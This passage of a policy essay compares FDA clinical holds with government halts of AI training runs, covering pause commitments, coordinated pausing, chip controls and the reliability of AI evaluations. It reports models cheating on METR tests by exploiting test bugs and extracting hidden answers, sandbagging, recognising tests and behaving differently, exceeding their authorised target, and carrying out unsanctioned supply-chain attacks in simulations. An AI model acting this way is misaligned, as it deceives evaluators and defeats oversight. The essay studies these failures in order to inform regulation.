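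In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause development. It no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". An April update recorded by Anthropic (2026) clarifies that the company is still free to pause whenever it thinks it appropriate. However, outsiders can no longer point to a rule that requires it to pause when it lacks that lead.

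*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives Anthropic's reasons. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would decide how fast the field moved, and the more careful ones would no longer be able to do their safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. In the formula's terms, it expects both *d* and *p* to be high.

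A company that would lose money by pausing has an obvious interest in this conclusion. Even taken at face value, it is a poor argument against a government halt. Anthropic describes a problem that arises when one developer acts alone, and the solution its policy favours is for third parties to govern all the relevant frontier developers and judge their arguments for safety. The policy also recommends that countries harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom. Anthropic has promised to keep to its stricter industry-wide recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same, and a regulator with power over all of them could provide that confidence.

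### Stopping a whole class of work

Drug regulators sometimes stop several sponsors at once. The 1997 hold on pig transplants covered every sponsor because all their trials carried the same risk of infection. In January 2003, the FDA similarly suspended American trials that used retroviruses to alter blood stem cells. A second child in a French gene-therapy trial, which the FDA did not control, had developed an illness resembling leukaemia, and the American trials used the same general technique.

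The FDA did this because the products shared a hazard, not because of competition. But in AI, a class-wide order would also solve much of the displacement problem. Suppose that three American developers each have a run with a 2% risk, and that a halt cuts each risk to 0.5%. If the risks are independent, the total risk falls by about 4.5 percentage points. Even if the halt were certain to cause a foreign run with a 3% risk, the total would still fall by about 1.5 points. If only one developer were halted, the same foreign run would raise the total.

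A shared hazard is the natural way to define the class. If investigators traced an attack to a particular way of rewarding agents during reinforcement learning, the order could cover every run that used it. This would be narrower than a halt to all frontier training and easier to justify to a company that had done nothing wrong. But if a regulator knew only that one model had become alarmingly good at hacking, it could not tell which other runs would produce the same skill, and would have to choose between halting one developer and halting all of them.

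A class-wide halt is also unfair to careful developers. Regenxbio objected when a tumour in a patient treated with one of its therapies led to a hold on the other as well. An AI company that had spent heavily on isolation and monitoring would have a similar complaint if the regulator halted its training because of a competitor's accident. If good safeguards never spared a company from a halt, it would have less reason to pay for them. The order could therefore exempt developers that show they do not share the fault, much as individual sponsors respond to a hold letter.

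### Agreements between developers

Developers could also agree to pause together. Alaga and Schuett (2023) set out a five-step scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and development. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work. They all study the capability, put precautions in place, and resume only when they have met agreed safety thresholds.

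The scheme has four versions of increasing strictness. In the weakest, only public pressure makes developers comply. In the next, developers sign an agreement. In the third, they all use the same auditor and promise to pause if any of their models fails the auditor's tests. In the last, the law requires both the tests and the pause. This is close to a class-wide clinical hold, except that a failed test triggers it automatically. Automatic stops leave less room for delay and lobbying, but their value depends on the quality of the tests.

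The voluntary versions raise an antitrust problem, because competitors who agree to hold back their products look a lot like a cartel. Alaga and Schuett raised this concern in 2023, and developers were still worried about it three years later. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. A halt ordered by a regulator would largely avoid the problem, since the companies would be obeying the law instead of making an agreement among themselves.

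Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that employees of the main developers sought government help in July 2026. Their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development if this ever became necessary. It did not call for an immediate slowdown. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to set the pace of the whole frontier.

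In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi counted 1,224 signatures on the letter, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist and several of Anthropic's co-founders. Both companies endorsed it. An early tally put the signatories at about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's. They were a small, self-selected group, though many were senior. Employees of SpaceX's AI business, formerly xAI, were notably absent from the signatories. The displacement formula would still apply to an agreement that left out one large developer.

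The letter is good evidence that people inside these companies feel the pressure described in the race model. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed it, said that no individual actor was willing to stop unilaterally. The letter is weaker evidence about *d*, because people who correctly expect a rival to overtake them if they stop alone may still be mistaken in thinking that a halt would make that rival more dangerous.

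Amodei went further in September and proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and its training processes.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

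Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The step matters for any halt because a company will be more willing to stop if someone can confirm that its rivals have stopped too. An evaluator inside the company can also see what a large training run is for, which the run's electricity use does not show.

Amodei says that pacing "does not mean halting model training" and that the aim is to give companies enough time to make their models safe. His November sequel proposes legislation with speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. In it, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He is referring to a general stop, and his reasons (the benefits of AI and the danger that authoritarian states will develop powerful AI first) apply less strongly to a halt of a few weeks on a single run. He also writes that a developer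 should be willing, or required, to hold back a model when something looks wrong.

Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from public deployment. That would remove much of the call's effect, because companies would still use the most capable models internally, where the models could help build their successors.

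Karpf questions whether the industry should set its own pace. He agrees that a commercial race makes harm more likely, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit agreed by the leading companies could protect their lead as well as the public, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which purpose it served. This is another reason to prefer a public regulator like the FDA, whose clinical holds are credible partly because it doesn't sell drugs.

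The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's reply to people who would rather wait for a law. He says legislation takes time and AI is advancing very quickly, so he wants companies to work on voluntary standards in parallel. Voluntary standards are a reasonable stopgap, but a company can abandon them when following them hurts its business, which is when they are most useful. Anthropic's revision of its own pause commitment shows how this can happen even at a company that takes the risks seriously.

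### Drug trials that move abroad

Displacement does happen in drug research, in a form that the fourth premise tends to obscure. The FDA can hold a foreign trial only if the sponsor has put it under an IND, so a company that wants to avoid the agency at an early stage can test its drug in another country first.

In its fiscal 2027 budget request, the FDA calls the current process duplicative and time-consuming, and says it has helped push early-stage work, including Phase 1 trials, to China and Australia. RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk*, an opinion article that favours lighter regulation of medical AI, reports this and the agency's proposed remedy, a faster notification pathway for some early studies. Australia already lets most early trials begin once an ethics committee has approved them and the sponsor has notified the regulator.

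An agency asking for a new pathway has some reason to stress the faults of the old one, and companies also go abroad for lower costs and quicker recruitment. Still, the admission complicates the comparison. If a hold sends a risky trial from Boston to Melbourne, it protects the people who would have enrolled in Boston and exposes others in Melbourne. Under drug law, this can count as a success because the regulator is responsible for the subjects of trials it controls, and the Australians will have their own ethics committee and can refuse to take part. But if an AI training run moved from California to another country and caused a catastrophe, Californians could still be among the victims.

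The FDA regains some influence through the American market. A sponsor that ran its early trials elsewhere will usually want to sell the drug in the United States. The agency accepts data from a foreign trial held outside an IND only if the trial followed good clinical practice and FDA inspectors can check it where necessary. Companies therefore have a reason to meet American standards even in trials that American officials cannot stop.

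This kind of influence may explain why drug regulation has not drifted towards the most permissive country. Carpenter and Ezell recount that Europe long had looser rules than the United States. Its regulators asked for cheaper experiments that looked at fewer kinds of risk and benefit, accepted summaries instead of full data, and approved drugs more easily. Europe then moved towards the American standard, and many observers now consider Europe the stricter of the two.

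This is encouraging for anyone who wants one country to go first. Carpenter and Ezell see early signs of similar copying in AI, since the United States, Japan and Canada all set up government AI safety institutes after Britain did. But a government gives up far more by halting a national champion than by setting up an institute. The drug precedent also took decades, and it concerned a risk that mostly stays with the patient. Carpenter and Ezell expect harmonised rules to matter far more for AI than for medicine because AI's risks can spread, and they warn that lenient countries might attract laboratories and data centres. They also have a reservation about strict uniformity, because if every country adopts the same rules, nobody finds out whether different ones would work better.

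### Markets, chips and governments

The European Commission has the closest AI equivalent of the FDA's market power. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, including against foreign companies that offer their models in the EU. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

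This is a serious threat to a developer that earns much of its income in Europe, but it works at a different stage from a clinical hold. A drug company needs trial data that regulators will accept, so regulators can influence its research years before it sells the drug. An AI developer can train a model, use it internally for a year and never offer it in Europe. The Act gives the Commission no express power to stop a training run. Losing the European market would also matter little to a Chinese company that sells mainly at home, or to a military laboratory that sells nothing.

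Computer chips give a government more direct influence over training, because nobody can train a frontier model without them. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced ones to China, though its policy has been unsteady. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent, but none had shipped. Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

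Tencent's 150,000 chips could perform the 10²⁶ operations of Salvador's proposed threshold in about 19 days, at the speed assumed earlier of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip. A government that approved those sales and then halted an American run would be raising *d* while trying to lower risk.

A developer can get around controls on physical chip exports by renting chips in another country over the internet. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule aimed at Chinese developers that had been using restricted chips in overseas data centres. Members of Congress were also trying to add tighter chip controls to the annual defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them, according to Lau and colleagues. A domestic halt would have the same loophole if it covered only training on American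 soil, because the developer could copy its checkpoint to a rented data centre abroad and continue there. The order would therefore have to apply to the company wherever it trained.

Chip controls are slow, however. They limit what a rival can train next year but don't stop a run on chips it already has. They can also make agreement harder. Amodei wants any slowdown to come with chip restrictions, better protection against theft and measures against unauthorised distillation, so that China does not overtake the United States and its allies. Those measures would reduce the chance that a halt hands the lead to a Chinese company. But the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development, as Alberto reports. In the race model, reducing a rival's capability and reducing enmity both help, but here reducing capability may make it harder to reduce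 enmity.

The American government did not want to slow down either. President Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins", which is close to a definition of high enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. They note that such coordination could also let teams agree to take more precautions than they would when competing.

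The White House took a small step in that direction after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in September 2026, announcing a hotline for reporting AI incidents and further talks between the two countries, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline doesn't commit either side to halt anything, but it could still help in the way the French leukaemia cases helped the FDA. A government that learned of a serious failure in the other country could check whether its own developers were using the same methods and stop them if they were. Each government would have to admit its failures to its main competitor in time to change a decision.

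## Evidence for ordering a stop: clinical endpoints and AI evaluations

Before a government halts a training run, or warns another government about one, it has to tell a dangerous run from a safe one. Drug regulators judge the danger of a clinical trial using endpoints, which are defined, measurable outcomes such as a death, a tumour or a blood test above a set level. The fifth premise of the analogy is that tests of AI models can supply good enough evidence to judge the danger of a training run.

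### How a drug trial measures harm

Doctors running a trial record adverse events, meaning any medical problems subjects have after taking the drug, whatever the cause. Cancer trials grade these events on the US National Cancer Institute's scale, where 1 is mild, 2 moderate, 3 severe, 4 life-threatening and 5 death. Many grades depend on numerical thresholds. For example, a damaged liver leaks an enzyme called ALT into the blood, and a patient who began with a normal level reaches grade 3 at more than five times the upper limit of normal and grade 4 at more than twenty times. Doctors at two hospitals will therefore give the same blood test result the same grade.

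The protocol also lists which events count as dose-limiting toxicities, reactions bad enough to stop doctors from raising the dose. A typical list includes most reactions of grade 3 or worse in the first few weeks, with exceptions for problems, such as nausea, that ordinary medicines can control.

Researchers often know what such an event leads to. Carpenter and Ezell point out that doctors can define liver damage and estimate the chance that it ends in a transplant or death, and that a whole subfield studies how cancer drugs affect the heart. One rule of thumb, Hy's law, applies to patients whose ALT rises to three times the normal limit while bilirubin, a waste product that the liver clears, rises to twice its limit. If only the drug can explain this, roughly one in ten such patients will die or need a transplant. Two cases in a trial are therefore a serious warning even if both patients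 recover.

Toxicologists use animal studies to set the first human dose. They look for the highest dose that does no significant harm to the animals, convert it to a human dose and usually divide by at least ten as a safety margin. If that dose is 62 milligrams per kilogram of body weight in rats, the standard conversion divides it by 6.2 to allow for body size, which gives 10 milligrams per kilogram. Dividing by ten then gives 1 milligram per kilogram, or 60 milligrams for a 60-kilogram adult.

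This method can fail badly. In London in 2006, six healthy volunteers received TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates immune cells, at one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated. All six suffered organ failure but survived. Staff had dosed them within minutes of one another, a design fault that the FDA now lists as a possible reason for a hold.

A protocol can also include a stopping rule, which the researchers write before they see any results. Suppose a trial will stop if at least three of the first ten patients have a severe reaction. This rule will stop the trial about 7% of the time if the drug's true rate of severe reactions is 10%, and about 83% of the time if the true rate is 40%. The researchers can calculate both figures in advance and choose a different rule if they dislike them. In many larger trials, an independent committee also reviews the results at planned intervals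 and can recommend stopping.

### The 3+3 rule

Phase 1 cancer trials have traditionally used a rule called 3+3 to decide whether to raise the dose. Three patients receive a dose. If none has a dose-limiting toxicity, the dose passes and the next patients get a higher one. If one does, three more patients receive the same dose, and it passes only if none of those three has a dose-limiting toxicity. In all other cases, the dose fails.

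Suppose a dose causes such a reaction in 30% of patients. The chance that the first three are all fine is 0.7³, or 34.3%. The chance that exactly one reacts is 3 × 0.3 × 0.7², or 44.1%, and the chance that the next three are then all fine is again 34.3%. The dose therefore passes with probability

0.343 + 0.441 × 0.343 ≈ 0.494.

A dose that badly harms 30% of patients passes about 49% of the time. The rule does better at the extremes, passing a dose that harms 10% about 91% of the time and one that harms 50% about 17% of the time. Statisticians have designed better rules, which use the results from every dose so far.

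Drug evidence is noisy, especially early on, so it would be unfair to reject AI tests just because they are noisy too. But in a drug trial, everyone agrees beforehand on what counts as a reaction, and anyone can calculate how often the stopping rule will make a mistake at a given reaction rate. If the rate is still unclear, doctors can treat more patients to get a better estimate.

### Surrogate endpoints

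When the outcome patients care about takes too long to observe, researchers measure a surrogate endpoint that they expect to predict it. Carpenter and Ezell give the examples of tumour growth in cancer and A1C, a measure of average blood sugar, in diabetes. They report that in some areas of medicine, regulators now approve most or all new drugs on the basis of surrogates.

The best-known failure of a surrogate endpoint involved heart attack patients. People with many irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors gave them drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo in patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed. The death rate was more than twice as high among patients on the drugs (63 of 755) as among those on placebo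 (26 of 743).

Researchers discovered this because they could count the deaths and compare them with the surrogate. Most AI evaluations are also surrogates, since they measure a model's performance on test tasks and not the damage it does. But nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes to use in checking whether a high score predicts one.

### Three results for one model

METR's best-known measure of an AI model is its 50% time horizon. METR gives the model software tasks that take a skilled person varying amounts of time, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In June 2026, METR published its attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, then a new OpenAI model (METR, 2026).

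The attempt ran into trouble because the model cheated. METR's definition of cheating covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model packaged exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup, and the estimate depended on how it scored these attempts:

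| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considered none of them robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work.

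METR decided before it began to count cheating as failure, but that rule suits only one of the questions a regulator might ask. A model that steals the answers to a programming test has not shown that it can do the programming, but it has shown some skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in a computer system, which might worry a regulator more. More test runs would narrow each interval, but the regulator would still have to decide which row of the table to use.

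METR nevertheless concluded that the model wouldn't enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This approach is reasonable when a measurement fails, but it works least well for models that break with the trend, which a regulator would most want to catch. METR's confidentiality agreement also required it to get OpenAI's approval for the post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

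Apart from the problem of cheating, AI evaluations can become too easy to measure a model's limits. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February, was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. The model could solve some of METR's hardest tasks, so the tests could not show the upper limit of its ability. Drug researchers have no equivalent problem, because they can count injured patients without needing a harder test for each new drug.

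METR has since added harder tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update includes open-ended work that requires judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

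These results are somewhat reassuring for anyone worried about AI systems taking over AI research. But they depend on human experts' opinions of the work, whereas a computer can check most programming answers. As models take on longer and less structured work, evaluators may have to rely more on expert opinions, which are slower to collect and easier to dispute.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

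A model's capabilities are what it can do when someone sets it a task and tries to get its best performance. Its propensities are what it tends to do in a given situation, such as whether it stays within its instructions when a task proves impossible. Whether it causes harm also depends on who has access to it, what safeguards are in place and how well potential victims protect themselves. For example, a model might be able to break into a hospital's computers but almost never try to without being told, and it might do no damage because the hospital has fixed the flaw it would have used.

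A single success can give evaluators strong evidence of a capability. OpenAI reported that its later model GPT-6 Astra built a complete attack on a web browser. When the browser opened a file, the attack escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. The company concluded from this and other tests that Astra had reached Critical, the highest level of hacking ability in its safety policy. The result was clear without a confidence interval and, like the tumour that led to the hold on Regenxbio's therapies, could justify immediate action.

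A failure to demonstrate a capability is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it. The testers may have used poor instructions or given the model too little time, or the model may have deliberately underperformed, a behaviour called sandbagging. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that researchers have observed sandbagging in experiments. AI evaluations can therefore give a regulator good reasons to stop some runs, but they are much less useful for deciding that a run doesn't need stopping.

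Propensities are harder to measure because they depend on the situation. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, while Astra never did. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, OpenAI also found that Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

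The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a less reassuring result, reporting on 28 September 2026 that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in its simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks reach a target through software or suppliers it relies on. OpenAI and AISI could both be right, since they put the model in different situations. But an official who had seen only OpenAI's test would think Astra was safer than its predecessor, the opposite of what AISI's test suggests.

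Evaluations can also miss harm that appears only in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which researchers retrained language models to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well on standard benchmarks as the more reliable versions. In another study, which covered more than 300,000 real medical interactions, models with strong scores gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

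The 3+3 rule avoids much of this difficulty because investigators count injured patients. The count is too small to reveal rare injuries, but it measures the harm the regulator wants to prevent. An AI regulator would usually have to infer a harm that has not yet happened from a model's capability or propensity, and could not test that inference by causing the catastrophe on a small scale.

### Models that recognise a test

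A patient's liver reacts to a drug the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial, but an AI model might behave differently in a test than in ordinary use because it can detect clues that the situation is artificial.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI models can tell tests from ordinary use. They collected 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use, and asked 12 models which were which. They scored the answers by AUROC, roughly the chance that a model will rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen one from ordinary use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model did best.

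The study shows that models can recognise tests when asked, but it doesn't show that they do so unprompted or behave differently as a result. It also assumes that the models answered honestly, which Li and colleagues could not check. Their records of ordinary use came from public sources and may not resemble any one company's traffic. The scores were also sensitive to the method, since the model that produced the ordinary records accounted for about 11% of the variation in how test-like those records seemed.

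Other evidence suggests that recognising a test can change how a model behaves. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers changed models' behaviour on safety tasks by altering the internal signals associated with test awareness. METR noticed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model so often said it was being evaluated that the results would have been unreliable. OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's system card, which reports its safety tests, that test awareness limits what its alignment evaluations show.

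These findings concern different things. A model may have an internal signal that distinguishes tests from real use, state that it suspects a test, or act differently because of that suspicion, and any one of these can occur without the others. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured. This matters to regulators too, because a model that never mentions a test may still have recognised it.

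One way evaluators can try to make tests more realistic is to take a real conversation, remove the AI's last reply and have the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the final messages but still found traces of the model that produced the original conversation. Developers can also study a model's behaviour in real use, as OpenAI does when it monitors internal work. This avoids the artificial setting, but by then the model is already operating on real systems.

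Even a fall in bad behaviour can be hard to interpret. METR said it was reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported overt misbehaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol, because this suggested that the company would also detect worse tendencies. METR could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since those models might have learned to evade detection. Fewer severe reactions in a drug trial are good news as long as the doctors are reporting them properly, but an AI evaluator also has to consider whether the model has only become better at hiding its faults.

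### How little a clean record rules out

Suppose a model completes *n* tests without misbehaving. If each test has the same chance *p* of misbehaviour and the tests are independent, the chance of a completely clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the results, statisticians set this chance at 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

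If a model completes 300 tests without misbehaving, the 95% upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour is about 1%, so the tests rule out only higher rates. If a company then gives the model a million similar tasks, a rate just below 1% would still mean almost 10,000 cases of misbehaviour. To rule out rates above 1 in 100,000, evaluators would need about 300,000 tests without misbehaviour.

The same calculation applies to drug research, but with far fewer subjects. If none of three patients reacts to a dose, the exact one-sided 95% upper bound on the reaction rate is about 63%, which offers little reassurance. AI evaluators can cheaply run thousands of tests and reset the model after each one. If sample size were the only problem, AI testing could be much more precise than early drug research.

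Running similar tests on an AI model 300 times gives less varied evidence than testing a drug on 300 patients. People differ in age, genes and general health, so doctors learn something from each new patient about how the drug affects others. An AI model's weights are the same in every run, and a weakness that the tests never touch will stay hidden however often evaluators repeat them. To learn more, evaluators have to vary the tasks as well as increase the number of runs.

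The calculation fails completely if the model always recognises a test and behaves well whenever it does. The 300 clean results then have the same cause, so they are not independent evidence about how the model behaves outside tests, and more clean results would add nothing to the first.

Partial recognition also weakens the bound. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves at some rate *r* whenever it thinks the task is real. Its average rate across the tests is then only 0.1 × *r*. If 300 clean tests rule out an average rate above 1%, they rule out only values of *r* above about 10%. At 99% recognition, they rule out nothing, since *r* can't exceed 100%. An AUROC score doesn't give the percentage of tests a model recognises, so evaluators usually won't know how much to correct the bound.

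### Harms that nobody has listed

All these calculations start with a known kind of failure and estimate how often it happens. Carpenter and Ezell argue that with frontier AI, regulators may not be able to identify the kinds of failure or estimate how often they happen. They draw on the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 described uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but can't assign them probabilities. A regulator might know, for example, that an AI agent could attack a power grid, but have no sound way to tell whether the chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

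AI may also involve what the economists John Kay and Mervyn King call radical uncertainty, in which people can't list the possible events. A new drug could in theory also do something no doctor has ever seen, but Carpenter and Ezell say that in practice the set of things that could go wrong is usually manageable, and regulators know where to look for most of the risk. They know to check the liver, for example, because so many drugs pass through it. An increasingly capable AI model, by contrast, could create new routes to harm that regulators wouldn't know to look for from past injuries.

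Red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, helps with this problem but doesn't solve it, because testers tend to look for dangers that somebody has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests that financial institutions ran before the 2008 crisis, which included bad scenarios but not a large enough fall in house prices.

The argument can be taken too far, because anyone can imagine a terrible outcome for almost any technology. Carpenter and Ezell warn against assuming that a horrific scenario justifies the most restrictive response, and say regulators should also consider how people would probably react to the danger. Their point is a good reason to distrust precise estimates of catastrophic risk, including reassuring ones, but it doesn't show that every kind of AI evidence is equally weak. For example, a regulator can still act on a demonstrated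 browser attack without listing everything else the model might do.

### Endpoints that took decades to develop

Supporters of regulation can reply that drug evidence was once immature too. Standards for reviewing drugs developed together with pharmacology and statistics, and the modern sequence of trial phases owes a lot to cancer research at the National Cancer Institute. Carpenter and Ezell add that experience at the FDA led to scientific findings that changed how it approves drugs, including its use of surrogate endpoints. If lawmakers had waited for today's endpoints before regulating drugs, companies would have had less reason to run the trials that produced them.

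This is a strong reply to the claim that AI needs mature tests before it can have a regulator. A duty to report results in a common format would help create better tests, as adverse-event reporting did for drugs. Carpenter and Ezell caution that this would probably take considerable time and investment.

The reply gives less support to any particular halt in the next few years. Human biology has barely changed since the 1960s, so doctors can use what they learned about liver damage from one drug when they test the next. AI evaluators test models that keep changing. METR had to rebuild its tasks because models had become too capable for them, and newer models seem better at recognising tests. Some knowledge will accumulate, such as how to detect cheating, but a regulator can't assume that another 50 years of work would make AI tests as reliable as a liver test.

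### Thresholds that developers already publish

Another reply is that developers have already written down what would make them stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 companies with published policies as of December 2025. Nine of the policies described capability thresholds (levels of ability that would require stronger protections), and eight included conditions for halting development. Meta, for example, said it would stop development if a model reached its critical risk threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk. The count predates Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral commitment to pause.

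Governments have begun to build on these policies. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The European code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their models have not yet reached. A regulator could therefore start from existing thresholds and hold a company to the ones it set for itself.

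Most of those words are much vaguer than a grade on the adverse-event scale. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical risk refers to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice. One of Anthropic's thresholds referred to a model's ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training. Two careful evaluators could see the same test results and disagree about whether they meet either threshold. Microsoft says it chose qualitative levels because they are more flexible while understanding of AI risk is still developing.

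The thresholds do establish what to look for. If a developer names automated AI research as a danger and a test shows a model doing it, the developer can hardly object that the finding is irrelevant. A regulator would still have to specify the test, the score that counts as crossing the threshold and how to treat cheating. Without those details, companies would keep a lot of influence over whether a halt happened, because most of the judgement would lie in how they interpreted the results.

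### Stopping because information is missing

The FDA can place a clinical hold on a trial when it doesn't have enough information to assess the risk. Unreliable AI evaluations might likewise be a reason to halt a training run, since the regulator can't establish that the run is reasonably safe.

In 1960 and 1961, before clinical holds existed, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly refused to clear thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe, because she found the company's evidence of safety inadequate. Much of her concern was about poor data and, later, reports of nerve damage. Early on, she did not know that the drug caused severe birth defects, but her refusals kept it off the general American market until doctors elsewhere discovered the harm.

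This answers much of Carpenter and Ezell's argument about unlisted harms. A regulator that can insist on adequate evidence may catch by accident some dangers that nobody has imagined, as Kelsey did, whereas one that has to name the danger before acting will miss them. Requiring evidence also makes the developer responsible for measurement, and the developer knows more about the model and can pay for the tests.

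But a power to stop work for lack of information needs a standard for how much is enough. The FDA's standard, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), is whether the IND contains sufficient information "required under § 312.23", the section that lists what a sponsor must submit. International guidelines add detail. For instance, a trial of up to two weeks normally needs two-week toxicity studies in two species, one of them not a rodent. A sponsor can plan to meet that requirement, and a court can check whether it did.

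AI has no comparable standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that computer scientists can't yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that AI systems will avoid specific harmful behaviours. A law that required such assurances would turn the power to order a stop into a general ban, because every frontier developer would fail. If the law required only that developers run some tests and submit the results, almost all of them would pass.

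A workable standard would have to fall between these extremes. It could require a minimum number and variety of tests, a search of the records for cheating, and an estimate of how easily the model recognises each test. Li and colleagues recommend reporting such estimates alongside benchmark results in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. With requirements like these, a regulator could say in advance what was missing and a developer could supply it, although they would not show how likely a catastrophe is.

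Officials would still have to use their judgement. METR had its own test results, access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire, but it could not produce a time horizon it trusted. It still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. One official might have found that sufficient, while another might have halted the model until METR could say whether the time horizon was 11 hours or 270.

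## Evidence for allowing work to resume

The sixth premise of the analogy is that evidence can show when work may resume. This requires a regulator that can say what evidence is missing, a company that can supply it and someone who can check it. If an official had halted GPT-5.6 Sol until METR could measure its time horizon, nobody could have said when the halt would end.

### How a clinical hold ends

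The letter that follows a clinical hold lists the deficiencies the sponsor has to correct. Under FDA guidance for sponsors, reviewers can raise other concerns about the trial in the same letter, but in a separate section marked as non-hold issues, and the sponsor has to leave these out of its reply. A reviewer can therefore ask for a better patient questionnaire, for example, without making the restart depend on it.

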